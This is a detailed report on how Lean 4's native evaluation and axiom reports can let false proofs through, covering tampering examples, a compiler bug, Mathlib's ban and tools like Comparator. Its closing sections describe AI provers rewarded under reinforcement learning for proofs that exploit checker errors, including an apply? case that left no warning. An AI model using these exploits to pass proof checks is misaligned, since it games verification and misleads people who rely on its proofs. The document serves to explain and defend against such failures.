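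Another participant, Mac, defended the feature for quick proofs about small pieces of software, especially those that call C code and so have no useful definition in the logic. This seems a fair use when the alternative is an ordinary test, since the proof relies on little beyond what the program already relies on. The defence doesn't apply to de Moura's worry that an important mathematical theorem could later turn out to rest on a compiler bug.

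Supporters of `bv_decide` argue that its annotations are a special case. Its program uses only replacements from Lean's core library, which Böving called some of the project's best-tested code. The Lean Language Reference likewise calls such uses "generally trustworthy", because the set of code to trust is fixed. But before 2026, someone who received a finished theorem could not easily tell whether `bv_decide` had produced it, because the axiom report listed the same axiom, `ofReduceBool`, for every use of native evaluation.

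Carneiro built an example to show how badly later inspection could fail. It contained a constant that was `false` in the logic, with a `csimp` annotation that made the compiler use `true`. The annotation was local, so it disappeared at the end of its section, but the compiled code stayed. The example also changed what `bv_decide` did in the file, so the proof of `False` appeared to come from that tactic. The proof's axiom report listed only `ofReduceBool`. Printing the definitions and asking Lean about annotations revealed nothing unusual. Only the compiler's intermediate code showed that the program returned `true`.

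No one would write this by accident, so it matters when a proof's author has a reason to cheat. It also means that printing and reading every program a theorem ran would not solve the problem.

A wrong replacement can also harm running programs. In another of Carneiro's examples, a constant is 0 in the logic and 6 in compiled code. Lean accepts a proof that 0 is a valid position in an array of three entries, so the compiled program skips the usual bounds check and reads position 6, past the end of the array.

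### October 2023: a random constant

The first failure exposed a gap in the axiom report. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) defined a constant that reads a random byte from the operating system and returns `true` if the byte is at least 128. A constant has one value in the logic, but the compiled code reads a new random byte each time it runs.

Carneiro then stated two theorems: that `reduceBool` of this constant is `false`, and that it is `true`. The kernel ran the compiled code once for each. With probability one in four, the first run returned `false` and the second `true`, so the kernel accepted both theorems, which together imply that `false` equals `true`. The contradiction came from two runs of the same compiled code returning different results, and kernel reduction of the constant played no part.

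Lean should not have allowed such a constant. The language models an input or output action as a function that takes the current state of the world and returns a result and a new state. A pure function, which depends only on its arguments, should have no world state to pass to the action and so no way to run it. But Lean had defined `IO.RealWorld`, the type of world states, as `Unit`, whose only value is `()`, so anyone could pass `()` to the action and run it.

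The axiom report for the contradiction was empty. The proof did not use `ofReduceBool`, because it compared two values of `reduceBool` and concluded nothing about the original constant. Even a user who allowed only Lean's three standard axioms would have accepted it. That makes this failure worse than the later ones, which all left at least one warning in the report. A text search for `native_decide` would also have missed the proof, since it used `reduceBool` directly.

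Carneiro suggested making `reduceBool` itself an axiom. The developers objected that compiled code had to be able to run it, so pull request 2654 created a separate axiom, `trustCompiler`, and made `reduceBool` depend on it. The first draft of this axiom stated `False`, because trusting the compiler does allow a proof of `False`. Carneiro soon noticed that "the robots" had found the axiom very effective. He presumably meant automatic proof search, which can prove anything from `False`. The developers changed the statement to `True`, which adds nothing to the logic, so the axiom serves only as a label in the report.

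The change first appeared in v4.2.0-rc2, a test version. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.2.0* (2023) dates the final version to 31 October 2023, three weeks after Carneiro's message.

`lean4checker` had rejected the contradiction from the start, but only because it loads definitions without their compiled code, which left the kernel with no program to run for the constant. It rejected a harmless theorem about a constant defined as `true` for the same reason. The tool's maintainer considered this the desired result. Carneiro thought the checker should accept such proofs and report the axiom, as Lean does, unless native evaluation had no place in the kernel at all. Rejection is safer for someone with an untrusted proof, but it also makes the tool useless for valid proofs by native evaluation.

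The example was hard to add to `lean4checker`'s tests because the file compiled only one time in four. The developers first ran it in a loop until it compiled. Carneiro proposed a more reliable version in which the program creates a file if it does not exist and deletes it if it does, so its answers alternate.

The repair made the dependence visible but did not remove the contradiction. Carneiro posted a variant that reached the random number through `implemented_by` and needed no access to the state of the world. He accepted that this one was his own fault, since anyone who uses `reduceBool` takes responsibility for every replacement behind it. He defined a soundness bug in Lean as a proof of `False` that passes the kernel and uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. The earlier proof, with its empty axiom report, met that definition. He suggested calling a contradiction that lists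 `trustCompiler` a "safety bug" instead.

### May to July 2025: a counter inside a pure function

The underlying mistake about input and output remained. In October 2023 the developers had also prepared pull request 2656, which hid the definition of `IO.RealWorld` so that nobody could supply a state by hand. But in May 2025 the definition was still `Unit`, with a note to make it opaque, so the change was either never merged or later reversed.

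Voss (2024) had meanwhile raised the problem again in *Semantics of IO don't match provable properties?*, with a program that prints "hello" and then goes back to the original state of the world to print "ok". In the logic, the second action starts from a world in which the first never happened, so printing "hello" has no effect on the final result, whereas a real computer cannot undo what it has printed.

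Rute asked for ways to prove `False` with `native_decide` that needed no new axioms or replacement annotations. Robin Arnez found one that used Lean's heartbeat counter, which measures how much work Lean has done. His function takes a number, performs an input or output action and returns the current count. Arnez called it on 100 and on 100 + 1 − 1. These are the same number, so the two results are equal in Lean's logic. But when the compiled code runs, the second call happens later and reads a different count, so `native_decide` proves that the results differ.

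Unlike the random byte, this worked every time. Rute found it the most interesting example so far because it fitted into a single proof and used only common tactics. A reviewer checking the surrounding file for suspicious definitions would have found none. The axiom report still listed the proof's use of native evaluation, so a check of the axioms would have caught it.

By late July the example no longer worked on the newest development version, and Rute thought someone had fixed the error. Arnez explained that the compiler had instead become better at inlining (copying a function's body into the place that calls it), which happened to hide the difference. A slightly altered example still proved `False`. A failed exploit is therefore weak evidence of a repair, since a change in the optimizer can break one example without removing the cause.

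Cameron Zwarich was already working on the cause in pull request 9631, which made `IO.RealWorld` opaque so that users could no longer construct a state of the world inside a pure function. The Lean Language Reference lists the change among the compiler improvements of a later release, along with a special constant that lets the compiler keep handling world states efficiently. Zwarich said that the change also covered the 2023 example, and that the example's axiom report would now always include `sorryAx`, which marks an incomplete proof.

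Another user, Parth Shastri, pointed out a related problem with `ST`, Lean's type for computations that modify memory internally. Zwarich wanted a plan for all the known errors in `native_decide`. He prioritized errors that people training models by reinforcement learning on Mathlib were likely to encounter over those that only a deliberate attacker would look for.

### Replacements that disagreed with their definitions

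The same discussion included `Int.divExact`, whose replacement looks wrong but isn't. The function divides one integer by another and takes as a third argument a proof that the division leaves no remainder. Lean's documentation shows that an `extern` annotation replaces it with optimized code. Arnez made it divide −1 by 2, which does leave a remainder. The logical definition gave −1, as if rounding −0.5 down, and the compiled code gave 0, as if rounding towards zero.

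This required a proof that 2 divides −1, which he derived from a contradiction he had created earlier by switching off the kernel's check. He conceded that the example did not really count. It gives no reason to think that the two versions differ on any input with a valid proof of divisibility. GMP has an exact division function with the same condition. When a user reported that it gave different answers on different processors, Glisse (2015), in *mpz_divexact bug for PPC64*, replied that its results are correct only if the divisor is known to divide the number. C programmers have to remember this condition, but Lean's type checker enforces it, so the annotation is safe as long as nobody has already proved a falsehood.

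Some replacements in the core library were wrong for ordinary inputs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0* (2025) records two corrections to string functions. The compiled version of `String.prev`, which returns the position of the character before a given position in a string, did not always match its definition. Characters in Lean's strings take up one to four bytes, so the result should be one to four bytes earlier, or 0 at the start of the string. The release notes list these among the properties that hold after the repair.

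The other correction was to `String.next`, which moves forward by one character. On 64-bit computers, it went wrong at position 2⁶³ − 1, the largest natural number Lean stores directly in a machine word before switching to a different representation. No real string is that long, but a theorem can still refer to such a position.

The release notes don't mention any proof of `False` from either function. In principle, a single input on which the two versions disagree is enough to prove `False`, provided that ordinary proof can establish the logical version's answer. Rute considered wrong `implemented_by` annotations the most likely source of trouble and said that the developers fix them as soon as someone finds one.

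### An axiom missing from the report

Version 4.23.0, released on 15 September 2025, also closed the second gap in the axiom report. Earlier versions of the command that collects axioms did not follow references from one axiom to another. The statement of `ofReduceBool` mentions `reduceBool`, which depends on `trustCompiler`, but the command stopped at `ofReduceBool`. According to the Lean Language Reference, the report for a theorem proved by `native_decide` could therefore leave out `trustCompiler`.

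Before the repair, the report in Carneiro's tampering example of May 2025 listed only `ofReduceBool`. After the repair, in January 2026, *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?* (Hanson, 2026) printed the report for a small `native_decide` proof, which listed both axioms.

This gap was much less serious than the one in 2023. A program that accepted only the three standard axioms would still have rejected the theorem because of `ofReduceBool`. But a program that searched the report only for `trustCompiler`, the axiom meant to mark these proofs, would have accepted it. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` had a similar limitation until version 9.2.

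### October 2025: zero minus one

Unlike the random constant and the wrong string functions, the bug that Irving (2025) reported in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* was a mistake in translating code. It affected `UInt64`, Lean's type of 64-bit integers, which wrap around when a result is out of range. Irving converted 2⁶⁴ to this type, which gives 0, and subtracted 1. The correct result is the largest 64-bit integer, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. `decide +kernel` proved that the result was this number, but `native_decide` proved that it was 1.

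Böving, who wrote the fix, noted that any function computing 0 − x would have revealed the error, so the size of the numbers didn't matter. A faulty simplification rule probably replaced 0 − x with x, by false analogy with 0 + x. The program used only a built-in type and two everyday operations, with no input or output and no user annotations. Someone could easily have run into the error while trying to prove a true theorem about machine arithmetic.

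Lean had replaced its compiler in August 2025, about eleven weeks before Irving's report (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.22.0*, 2025). The old compiler may or may not have had the same error, but any confidence users had gained from running it for years did not carry over to the new one. De Moura's 2022 comparison with GMP had relied on this kind of testing through long use.

Irving found the error through unit tests for an interval arithmetic library, which had already caught a mistake in how Lean compiled `UInt64`. Böving suggested fuzzing the code generator, which means feeding it many random programs and looking for wrong results. Lean is well suited to this because the kernel can compute the expected answer for small programs. Fuzzing would miss errors shared by the kernel and the compiled code, and it could not test partial functions, which the kernel cannot evaluate.

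Böving announced the fix, pull request 11042, less than five hours after the report. Irving confirmed on 19 November that v4.26.0-rc1 included it. In the meantime, users of v4.25.0-rc2 could switch to a nightly build or avoid `native_decide` for proofs about machine integers.

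## Restrictions on native evaluation in the Lean community, 2022 to 2026

Lean's developers warned mathematicians against native evaluation well before most of these errors were discovered. In the February 2022 discussion that Cheval started, Gabriel Ebner recalled that `reduceBool`, through which the kernel calls compiled code, was never intended for formalized mathematics. He thought a theory of Lean's logic could treat it like `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Ulrik Buchholtz was puzzled, because Lean's documentation recommended the feature for proof by reflection. De Moura confirmed Ebner's account the next day, saying the feature was for users who don't mind a large trusted base with many bugs, such as people who verify software with complex solvers like Z3 and CVC5.

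De Moura also worried that a malicious contributor to Mathlib, a large project with many contributors, could exploit a compiler bug to get an invalid proof into the library. External checkers would be little help, because each would need its own fast implementation of `reduceBool`, which is a lot of work. He wanted Mathlib to ban the feature but had no objection to it in experiments or in software projects whose members are all honest.

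Carneiro also favoured a ban, with a possible exception for a clearly marked folder. He argued that some applications have a larger "trust budget" than others, and that native evaluation suits proofs like Appel and Haken's, where the computation would otherwise be infeasible. Kevin Buzzard, who leads an effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, said that mathematicians already accept much worse. He gave the example of the ternary Goldbach theorem, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Hundreds of pages of mathematics cover the numbers above about 10³⁰, but the rest, he said, were covered by a program that someone wrote and ran once, and that perhaps nobody else ever looked at.

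By that standard, a proof by native evaluation is a clear improvement. This is a good argument for accepting such a proof as a published result, but a weaker one for adding it to Mathlib, where thousands of later theorems could depend on it and so inherit its axiom.

### Mathlib's ban and its linter

Mathlib banned `native_decide`. Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax* explains that the tactic trusts the entire compiler, which is so large and complicated that a proof of `False` is "probably possible". The linter, a program that warns about undesirable code, also flags outdated tactics such as `cases'`, which are only a matter of style.

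Until 2025 the ban depended on reviewers noticing the tactic. In May of that year, Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, pointed out that none of Mathlib's automatic tests enforced it, and offered a linter about 40 minutes later. Damiano Testa asked whether the linter should look for the axiom `ofReduceBool` instead of the tactic. The two approaches catch different things:

| How native evaluation gets into a proof | Linter that looks for the tactic | Axiom report |
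|---|---|---|
| `native_decide` or `decide +native` | Finds it | Shows it |
| `decide (config := { native := true })` | May miss it | Shows it |
| `bv_decide` | Does not look for it | Shows it |
| `ofReduceBool`, written out by hand | Does not look for it | Shows it |
| A lemma from another project that used any of these | Does not see it | Shows it |

According to its documentation, the linter can miss the long form of `decide`. Anyone who wants to hide native evaluation has easier options, such as defining a new tactic with a harmless-looking name. Rute (2025) cited Carneiro's random constant when he warned people who write their own checks against banning tactics by searching for text patterns.

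Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, at first thought an axiom check would make the linter unnecessary, but partly changed his mind because a linter gives quick feedback and can include an explanation of why Mathlib forbids the tactic. An axiom check is slower because it has to follow every lemma a theorem uses. Eric Wieser suggested checking the whole library in one pass, so that the program would visit each lemma once and store the result. Julian Berman proposed running `nanoda` on Mathlib, which would check both the proofs and their axioms.

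By January 2026, Mathlib was running `nanoda` every day with settings that allowed the three standard axioms and `trustCompiler`, even though Mathlib bans native evaluation. Hanson (2026) asked about this in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, and Chris Bailey explained that the definition of `reduceBool` in Lean's core library refers to `trustCompiler`. Since `nanoda` also checks the core library, its settings must allow the axiom even though no Mathlib proof uses it.

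Allowing `trustCompiler` does no harm in `nanoda`, because the axiom only states `True`, `ofReduceBool` is not on the list of permitted axioms, and `nanoda` cannot run compiled code. It would be dangerous in a script that only compared Lean's own axiom report with the same list. Robin Arnez posted a proof of `ofReduceBool` whose only axiom is `trustCompiler`, so a theorem proved by native evaluation could pass such a script.

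### Proposals to allow some native proofs

Some users thought the ban excluded too much. In *idea*, Meiburg (2025) believed that mathematicians distrusted `native_decide` mainly because of `implemented_by`, an annotation that lets anyone replace a function's implementation without proving the two equivalent. He proposed an option that would make the tactic fail if the program used `implemented_by` or `extern`. It would still allow `csimp` replacements, which require a theorem that the two functions are equal. A separate axiom would mark the calls that passed this check.

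Wieser replied within minutes that without these replacements, compiled code couldn't even add two natural numbers. Meiburg found that the arithmetic used `extern`, so he suggested forbidding only `implemented_by`. Wieser then pointed out that `extern` can also replace one Lean function with another. A programmer can give a Lean function a C name with the `export` annotation, then use `extern` to make a different Lean function run it.

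A month later, Wieser added that `csimp` was unsafe too. Carneiro's tampering example of May 2025 shows one way to abuse it. The "theorem" behind the example's `csimp` annotation was a definition that referred to itself. It was marked unsafe, which exempted it from the usual checks. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the `csimp` problem was fixable but not urgent.

Carneiro thought that Meiburg really wanted a list of the replacements behind a native computation, similar to an axiom report. Users could then approve the ones for natural numbers once and check only the others. But nobody can reconstruct this list afterwards, because the compiler's output does not record which `csimp` rules it applied, so the compiler would have to log them during compilation. Carneiro had met the same obstacle in his own checker, Lean4Lean. Carneiro (2023) reported that it did not support `reduceBool`,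 although he had thought a fair amount about how to do it.

Böving defended native evaluation on different grounds. In *About native_decide*, a discussion started by Moreira-Rosa (2025), he thought that a system for proof by reflection could be perfectly safe if its designers control all the code it executes and an attacker can choose only the input. In `bv_decide`, for example, an attacker may supply any statement about bits, but the same program always checks the certificate.

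This answers the objection about replacement annotations, because nobody can add new ones to a fixed program. It offers less protection against compiler bugs, because a fixed program can still contain a miscompiled operation, and an attacker who controls the input can look for an input that triggers it. The error in 0 − x, which Irving reported a month after Böving's message, could have affected such a program.

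Weiyi Wang agreed with Böving about personal projects but not about Mathlib. He wrote that if people came to believe Mathlib might be wrong because of `native_decide`, the idea would be "contagious" even if it weren't true. The harm he described to the library's reputation doesn't depend on how reliable the compiler is. A single bad theorem would make users wonder about everything built on it, and they would have to recheck a great deal to settle the question.

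The ban hardly affects some mathematicians. Buzzard doesn't allow native evaluation in his Fermat project, but he pointed out that this was an easy promise, because the proof is conceptual and he saw no place where a big computation would help. The ban affected Alfredo Moreira-Rosa a little more. He was writing a tactic for checking physical dimensions, such as whether an energy can equal a mass times a speed, and used `native_decide` as a stopgap while he worked on a version that went through the kernel. The kernel version was about 10 times slower. That slowdown is probably acceptable for small checks like his, but the kernel may never finish checking a SAT certificate of several gigabytes.

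In December 2025, Mirek Olšák argued that Lean users should eventually come to trust `native_decide`, because the kernel will never match the speed of compiled code. He said that someone would first have to verify the compiler, and that the tactic would have to record which unproved replacements it had used. Wang mentioned a recently fixed case in which a replacement had conflicted with the logic, and asked how the developers would make sure to catch the next one. Olšák proposed a trusted set of carefully checked functions, with `native_decide` reporting any program that used functions outside it. Böving preferred separate evaluators that users could trust, because if the existing compiler were verified, every change to it would require repairs to the proof.

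### The Equational Theories Project

The same arguments came up in the Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration that used Lean to determine which simple algebraic laws imply which others. Shreyas Srinivas objected to `native_decide` there because the project ran `lean4checker`, which rejects proofs that use it, and he preferred fixing the proofs to turning off the checker.

In May 2025 the project's members discussed how useful it is to check a theorem's axiom report for `ofReduceBool`. Carneiro thought the check was nearly useless, except to confirm that the axiom is absent. If the axiom appears, the theorem could depend on any number of replacements, and the report lists none of them. Even a reader who shared Böving's confidence in `bv_decide` could not tell from the report whether that tactic had introduced the axiom.

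Carneiro suggested giving `bv_decide` its own axiom. Böving pointed out that anyone else could use that axiom too, and Carneiro agreed that it would help with bookkeeping but not against an adversary. Böving then suggested that the report print the program that the compiled code had run, but Carneiro's tampering example defeats this as well.

Srinivas was more concerned with ordinary project management. A large development can contain good and bad uses of `ofReduceBool`, just as it can contain several kinds of `sorry`, and he wanted to distinguish the ones a tool had inserted from the ones he had written and meant to remove. He had the same complaint about Veil, a verification tool that by default puts a `sorry` in place of the proof when an outside solver has checked a theorem. Srinivas's problem is much easier to solve than Carneiro's because nobody is trying to hide anything.

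### One axiom for each computation

Srinivas got more or less what he wanted in Lean 4.29. Breitner announced the change on 3 February 2026 in pull request 12217, which implemented proposal 12216. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026) lists the change under "One Axiom per Native Computation".

Previously, the kernel called the compiled program while checking a proof. Now the tactic calls it, using the function `nativeEqTrue`. According to Lean's documentation, this function takes an expression `e` whose value is `true` or `false`, compiles it, runs it and checks that the result is `true`. It then adds the axiom `e = true`, which the tactic uses to finish the proof. The kernel treats this axiom like any other and does not run the program.

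Breitner gave the axiom reports for a test theorem called `bv_axiomCheck`, whose proof uses `bv_decide`. Before the change, the report was

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
 Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
```

and afterwards it was

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
 bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The last axiom name in the new report includes the names of the theorem and the tactic that created the axiom. Ctrl-clicking it in an editor opens the place in the source where the axiom was created. A theorem that depends on five native computations now has five such axioms. Morrison also asked for a short explanation with each axiom, so that users of `bv_decide` would learn that they don't have to trust the outside solver but do have to trust the code that checks its certificate.

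Suppose someone uses `native_decide` to prove `isPrime 341`, with the faulty replacement from the earlier example. The compiled code still returns `true`, and Lean still accepts the theorem. But the theorem now depends on an axiom about 341 specifically. A suspicious reader can try to prove or disprove that axiom's statement with `decide`, which uses the logical definition and finds that 341 is not prime. Under the old system, the report would have listed the same two names as for every other native proof.

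The change also makes native proofs easier to reason about, because they no longer depend on the kernel's special treatment of `reduceBool`. A new axiom can be false, but it is an ordinary assumption, so a contradiction derived from it is not evidence of a flaw in the kernel. Carneiro's two runs of a random constant would now produce two visible axioms that contradict each other.

The compiler, the runtime and every replacement annotation remain in the trusted base of a native proof. In one respect, users must trust slightly more than before. The old kernel ran the program itself, so a faulty tactic could not falsify the result. Now `nativeEqTrue` supplies the result, and nothing checks that the program ran or returned `true`. The report still does not list the replacements that the program used, so Carneiro's request from the year before remains open.

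### What tools have to change

Many tools decide whether to accept a proof by looking for certain names in its axiom report. The new axioms affect them differently:

| Rule | Native proof before Lean 4.29 | Native proof since Lean 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the three standard axioms | Rejected | Rejected |
| Reject `ofReduceBool` and `trustCompiler`, accept the rest | Rejected | Accepted |
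| Accept the three standard axioms, `ofReduceBool` and `trustCompiler` | Accepted | Rejected |

A tool that follows the rule in the middle row is now unsafe, and its operator gets no warning. Such a tool was always a poor idea, because it also accepts any axiom that a user makes up. A tool meant to allow native proofs has a harder problem, since it can't list the new axiom names in advance. It could accept every name containing `_native`, but someone could give a made-up axiom such a name. Böving had found the same flaw in a special axiom for `bv_decide`. To check native proofs reliably, the tool would have to run each computation again with a trusted compiler and a trusted set of replacements.

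The old axioms still exist. The June 2026 version of the Lean Language Reference describes the machinery around `trustCompiler` as deprecated and says it will eventually be removed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) does not list this removal among its breaking changes. Until the developers remove the machinery, a proof can call `ofReduceBool` directly, so tools should account for both the old and new kinds of axiom.

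In June, the manual's advice on axiom reports was still that `trustCompiler` indicates native evaluation and that any other unfamiliar name is a custom axiom. Someone who follows this advice will mistake a native computation for an assumption that the author invented, though this errs on the side of caution.

### Why checkers cannot confirm a computation

Checkers do not have Lean's compiler, and the replacements may be C functions with no counterpart in the logic. Before Lean 4.29, checkers therefore could not confirm that `reduceBool test` equals `true`, and `lean4checker` rejected native proofs.

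Since Lean 4.29, a checker finds an axiom in a native proof instead of a computation to evaluate, and it can confirm that the theorem follows from that axiom. This is an improvement, because the checker can now verify everything in the proof except the computation. But `lean4checker` has no list of permitted axioms, so it should now accept native proofs that it used to reject. A project that relied on it to keep them out would need a separate axiom check.

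`nanoda` does have such a list. According to *nanoda lib*, it stops by default as soon as it finds an axiom that is not on the list, even if no theorem uses it. Users can make it skip these axioms and report an error only when something depends on them, which is how Mathlib runs it. Most users will want the second behaviour, since Lean's core library declares `sorryAx` for tactics to use.

### Honest and malicious proofs

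How many of these checks a proof needs depends on whether it counts as an honest or a malicious attempt under the manual's definitions. An honest attempt may include bugs in the author's own tactics, but no code that serves only to get around the system. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious, regardless of intent.

According to the manual, the blue check marks that an editor shows beside accepted theorems are enough for everyday honest work. They appear even if an imported lemma is incomplete, so the manual recommends an axiom report as the next step, and then a run of `lean4checker`. None of these checks is enough against a determined attacker, because building a Lean file can run any program its author chooses. After that, the results of further checks on the same computer can't be trusted.

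The manual's favorable assessment of `bv_decide` therefore applies only to files without malicious code, since such code can change what the tactic does, as it did in Carneiro's example. An axiom with `bv_decide` in its name is not a reason to trust an unreviewed AI proof.

For proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI", the manual recommends a tool called *Comparator*. Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, wrote it for the AIMO competitions, in which language models solve mathematical problems. The person setting the problem writes a trusted challenge file that states the theorem without a proof. The solver submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

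1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what they can change on the computer.
2. It exports the results as text, because a malicious author could craft Lean's own binary files to attack a program that loads them.
3. It compares every definition that the statement uses, so that the solver can't change what "prime" means.
4. It rejects the proof if it depends on an axiom that is not on the operator's list.
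5. It replays the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the operator wishes, through `nanoda` as well.

The example settings list only the three standard axioms, so comparator rejects a native proof at step 4. An operator could add the axiom for a particular computation to the list, but step 5 would then accept that axiom without testing it. The operator also has to trust the sandbox. The recommended command works around a weakness in the sandbox that, according to the instructions, Linux 7.1 should fix.

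Comparator can still accept a worthless answer if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope of getting `True` or `False`. The solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. According to Comparator's documentation, a person or another program must therefore always review such solutions.

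### Rules for benchmarks

*Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved if and only if comparator accepts the submission. Solvers may use all of Mathlib and add their own files, but they may not edit the challenge or the settings. The benchmark permits only the three standard axioms, so a proof by `native_decide` does not count, even if the theorem is true and the computation is correct.

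Not everyone who receives an AI proof has a trusted challenge file. The tool LeanParanoia examines a theorem without one and reports `native_decide` as the use of a disallowed axiom. According to its documentation, it cannot guarantee complete soundness, and anything critical should be compared with a trusted statement. Rute (2025) added that people who train models need a check fast enough to run during training, which rules out rechecking all of Mathlib each time.

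These rules matter because AI systems use the tactic. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) reported that Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 had produced proofs with it, and considered most of these uses benign. The mathematician Thomas Bloom asked why Lean had a tactic that could prove false statements. Buzzard answered that Lean is also a programming language, and that an honest user can rely on its calculations as people rely on Python's.

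GasStationManager proposed accepting a native proof only if someone could also prove the same goal without native evaluation, and wrote an AI agent to look for such proofs. The agent eventually replaced every use of `native_decide` in Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and in a few of Kimina Prover's published proofs. Most of these uses were small computations for base cases. Böving noted that the method could not work for certificates of hundreds of megabytes, because the replacement would be just as hard for the kernel to check. For the small computations, Morrison preferred to ask the developers of AI provers to turn off `native_decide` by default.

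## Proofs generated under reward, 2025 and 2026

An AI prover is a language model trained to write formal proofs, and whether it uses `native_decide` depends largely on how its developers trained it. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of this training. The model writes many proofs, Lean checks them, and the model becomes more likely to write proofs like the ones Lean accepted. If Lean or the software around it accepts some invalid proofs, the model can learn to write those too.

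### Acceptance as the reward

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe the training of a prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In an early stage, called expert iteration, the model attempts problems it has not yet solved, and every proof that Lean accepts becomes an example for the next version to imitate. The reinforcement learning stage repeats these steps:

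1. The training program picks 256 theorems that are hard but that the model can sometimes prove.
2. The model writes 32 proofs of each theorem.
3. Lean checks all 8,192 proofs. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.
4. The program compares each proof with the others for the same theorem and makes the better ones more likely in future.

The last step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization. In its standard form, the program calculates each proof's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the proof's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training favours or discourages the proof.

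Suppose Lean accepts only one of the 32 proofs. The mean reward is 1/32, about 0.031, and the standard deviation is √(1/32 × 31/32), about 0.174. The accepted proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, or about 5.6, and each rejected proof gets −0.18. The calculation does not depend on why Lean accepted the proof, so the advantage is 5.6 whether the proof is valid or exploits an error.

More generally, if Lean accepts k of n proofs, each accepted proof has an advantage of √((n − k)/k):

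| Accepted proofs out of 32 | Advantage of an accepted proof | Advantage of a rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 |

An exploit therefore gets the most reward on theorems for which the model almost never finds a valid proof. On an easy theorem, it gets no more reward than the valid proofs alongside it.

False theorems are the extreme case, because only an exploit can earn a reward on them. They occur because people and programs make mistakes when translating problems into Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. They found 398 defects that a program could confirm, including theorems with counterexamples and theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. DeepSeek's rule of choosing only theorems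 that the model can sometimes prove should remove most false ones. But a theorem counts as provable if Lean accepts a proof of it, so the rule stops working once the model has an exploit.

Researchers have tried more detailed rewards, with modest results. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) compares several on a model that starts at 63.1% on miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems. It reports 68.4% with a plain success-or-failure reward, and slightly lower scores when proofs were rewarded for the kind of automation they used or for how efficiently they reduced the number of open goals. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds a reward for individual tactics, which raises the miniF2F score from 55.3% to 56.3%, a gain about the size of the reported uncertainty. Lean also supplies this extra feedback, so a tactic that wrongly appears to succeed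 would earn the extra reward.

### What native evaluation adds

If a proof uses only kernel reduction, Lean can wrongly accept it because of an error in the kernel, in the front end that reads the source and prints messages, or in the harness that runs Lean and records the outcome. A proof that uses `native_decide` can also be wrongly accepted because of an error in the compiler, the runtime or any replacement annotation that its program uses.

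Training can also make `native_decide` more common even if the model has never found an error in it. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives a proof that runs out of time the same reward as one with a syntax error. Under such a rule, a correct proof by `decide` gets no reward if the kernel takes too long, while the same computation in compiled code may finish in time.

For most false statements, `native_decide` fails because the compiled program correctly returns `false`. It can prove a false statement only when the compiled program disagrees with the logical definition, as in the case Irving reported in October 2025, when `native_decide` proved that 0 − 1 equals 1 for 64-bit integers. A model might run into such a mismatch while guessing at a theorem about machine arithmetic, and would then be rewarded for the proof.

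To use the mismatch on an unrelated theorem, the model would first have to turn it into a proof of `False`. The same few lines would then prove every theorem in the training set. A model is unlikely to find such a proof by trial and error, but it may not have to, because Lean users have posted working ones online, including the heartbeat-counter example. Alex Meiburg made a similar point about Lean code that runs operating system commands. A large language model's general training data surely includes some such code, even if none appears in its training on proofs.

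### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and apply?

The best-documented case of a prover exploiting an error in Lean depended on the tactic `apply?` and involved no native evaluation. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might prove the current goal and prints suggestions. If no lemma finishes the proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder, much as `sorry` does, so that the user can keep working. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.

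In Lean 4.9.0, the warning could disappear. Thomas Zhu gave a minimal example in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

Lean processes it as follows:

1. The second line mentions a type without saying which universe it belongs to. The theorem's statement doesn't settle this either.
2. `apply?` finds no proof of `False` and inserts its placeholder. Lean normally uses this kind of placeholder where it has already reported an error, so it suppresses the errors that follow. But `apply?` has not reported one.
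3. Lean cannot resolve the universe and gives up on the theorem before sending it to the kernel. The placeholder suppresses the error message that should appear here.
4. Lean reaches the end of the file without printing an error or a warning, but the theorem `f` does not exist.

The kernel never received the theorem, so it accepted nothing false, and no later proof could have used `f`. But a harness that checks only Lean's messages would count this as a success. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that the harness for that prover relied on warning messages and that the new prover's harness probably did too.

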